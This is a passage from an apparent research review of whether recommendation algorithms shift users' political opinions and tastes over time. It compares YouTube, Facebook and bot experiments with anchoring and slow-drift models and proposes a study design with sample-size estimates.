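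If steps of this size accumulated, fifty videos from one side would move a viewer 64% to 95% of the way to that side's position. That is hard to reconcile with the Facebook results, where three months of a changed feed moved people at most about a quarter of the way. The comparison is loose, because a post that someone scrolls past is a much weaker influence than a video, but it suggests that much of the immediate effect fades, as an anchor's does, or that later videos persuade less than the first.

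In the fourth experiment, 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences became more extreme. Escalation had no detectable effect, although moderates' attitudes did depend on which side the videos took. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's own recommendations did not escalate, and that the recommendations after extreme videos were slightly more moderate on average.

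Other researchers have studied the recommender using bots, which have no tastes that could change. Liu and colleagues describe work by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), whose bots started with the viewing histories of real people. When a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became more moderate too. YouTube's estimate θ therefore seems to give recent views a large weight, unlike the whole-history estimates in the models of Rossi and colleagues and of Lankireddy and colleagues. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports that Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the bot study, expected people who followed the algorithm at random to see less radical content than they typically do.

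### Small drift or a weak test

The Facebook experiments and the second half of the experiment on X took away something people were used to, so they tested whether drift reverses, not whether it occurs. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, removing an item does not change the user's interest in it. A null result after exposure is reduced is therefore compatible with strong reinforcement in the past. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that reducing like-minded content may have a smaller effect than increasing it would.

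People's opinions might also have settled over years of use before the experiments began. If so, newer users should respond differently from long-time users. Nyhan and colleagues found no evidence that responses varied with how long ago people had joined Facebook. This counts somewhat against the explanation, but the analysis was exploratory and the study did not specifically recruit new users.

The treatment was weaker than the percentages suggest. It removed about 51 of the 143 like-minded posts that an average participant saw each day. But only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user sees is political, so the treatment may have removed as few as three or four like-minded political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues demoted all like-minded content because, they argue, non-political posts can carry political cues too. People also hear about politics from friends, television and other websites.

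The null results are stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. If a few weeks of recommendations typically moved political opinions as quickly as α = 0.1 per item implies, experiments with tens of thousands of people would have detected it. A study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, cited by Liu and colleagues, also found that increasing the supply of balanced news had no detectable effect on attitudes. The evidence is consistent with a drift of around a tenth of a standard deviation within weeks when people first encounter an algorithm, and little further change over the next few months. It doesn't rule out a slow drift over several years, or a large one in a small group of susceptible users. Nyhan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each acknowledge part of this uncertainty.

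These results also can't be applied directly to films or songs. A person's party, friends and other media can all anchor an opinion about gun control. A taste for a musical genre may have much less support and so drift more easily, or people may be more likely to get bored with it. The experiments on songs and paintings that Curmei and colleagues cite were too short to settle this.

### Measuring the parameters of a model

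All of these experiments compare group averages. None fitted an update rule to individual people's histories, which would be needed to estimate quantities such as α or η for each user. The parking-price estimate by Ray and colleagues comes closest, but it describes the drivers on one block as a group.

A suitable study would randomly assign people to see one of several amounts of a topic, then continue the exposure for some and stop it for others. At regular intervals, all participants would choose from the same test menu of unfamiliar items. The menu would not depend on θ, so differences in choices would reflect p rather than the supply. The platform would not use these choices to update its recommendations. It would also have to hold fixed the accounts people follow, or vary them separately.

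Much of the evidence for whether users have an anchor would come from the period after exposure. Suppose two hypothetical users start at p = 0 and see content at q = 1. One has no anchor and moves 1% of the remaining distance each week. The other follows Rossi and colleagues' anchored rule, with weekly weights of α = 0.277, β = 0.700 and γ = 0.023. In weeks without content, this second user returns towards p₀, as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model.

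| Time of measurement | Slow attraction | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 weeks of exposure | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Week 11, if exposure stopped in week 7 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Week 52, if exposure continued | 0.41 | 0.08 |

An experiment that ended after seven weeks could not distinguish the two users, but they would differ clearly after four weeks without the content or a year with it. If a user were bored, their interest would fall during exposure and then recover. Testing several levels of exposure would show whether the response grows in proportion to it.

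Detecting small effects requires many participants. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,100 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. If only a quarter of that effect remained four weeks after exposure, as in the anchored example, the comparison would need about 17,000 per group. Measuring everyone's preferences beforehand reduces the number of people needed.

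Estimating one person's sensitivity is harder still. If a single test menu measures someone's taste with an error of half a standard deviation, detecting a shift of 0.12 in that person would take about 270 menus before the exposure and 270 after. A more realistic aim is to pool the data and estimate how sensitivity varies across the population. This would also show whether an average near zero comes from people moving in opposite directions, as biased assimilation predicts.

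Such a study has to increase some people's exposure, which Nyhan and colleagues avoided for ethical reasons. Showing people more partisan content for a year would be hard to justify. Using genres of music or film instead would raise fewer objections and would test the models on the kind of taste that many of them describe.
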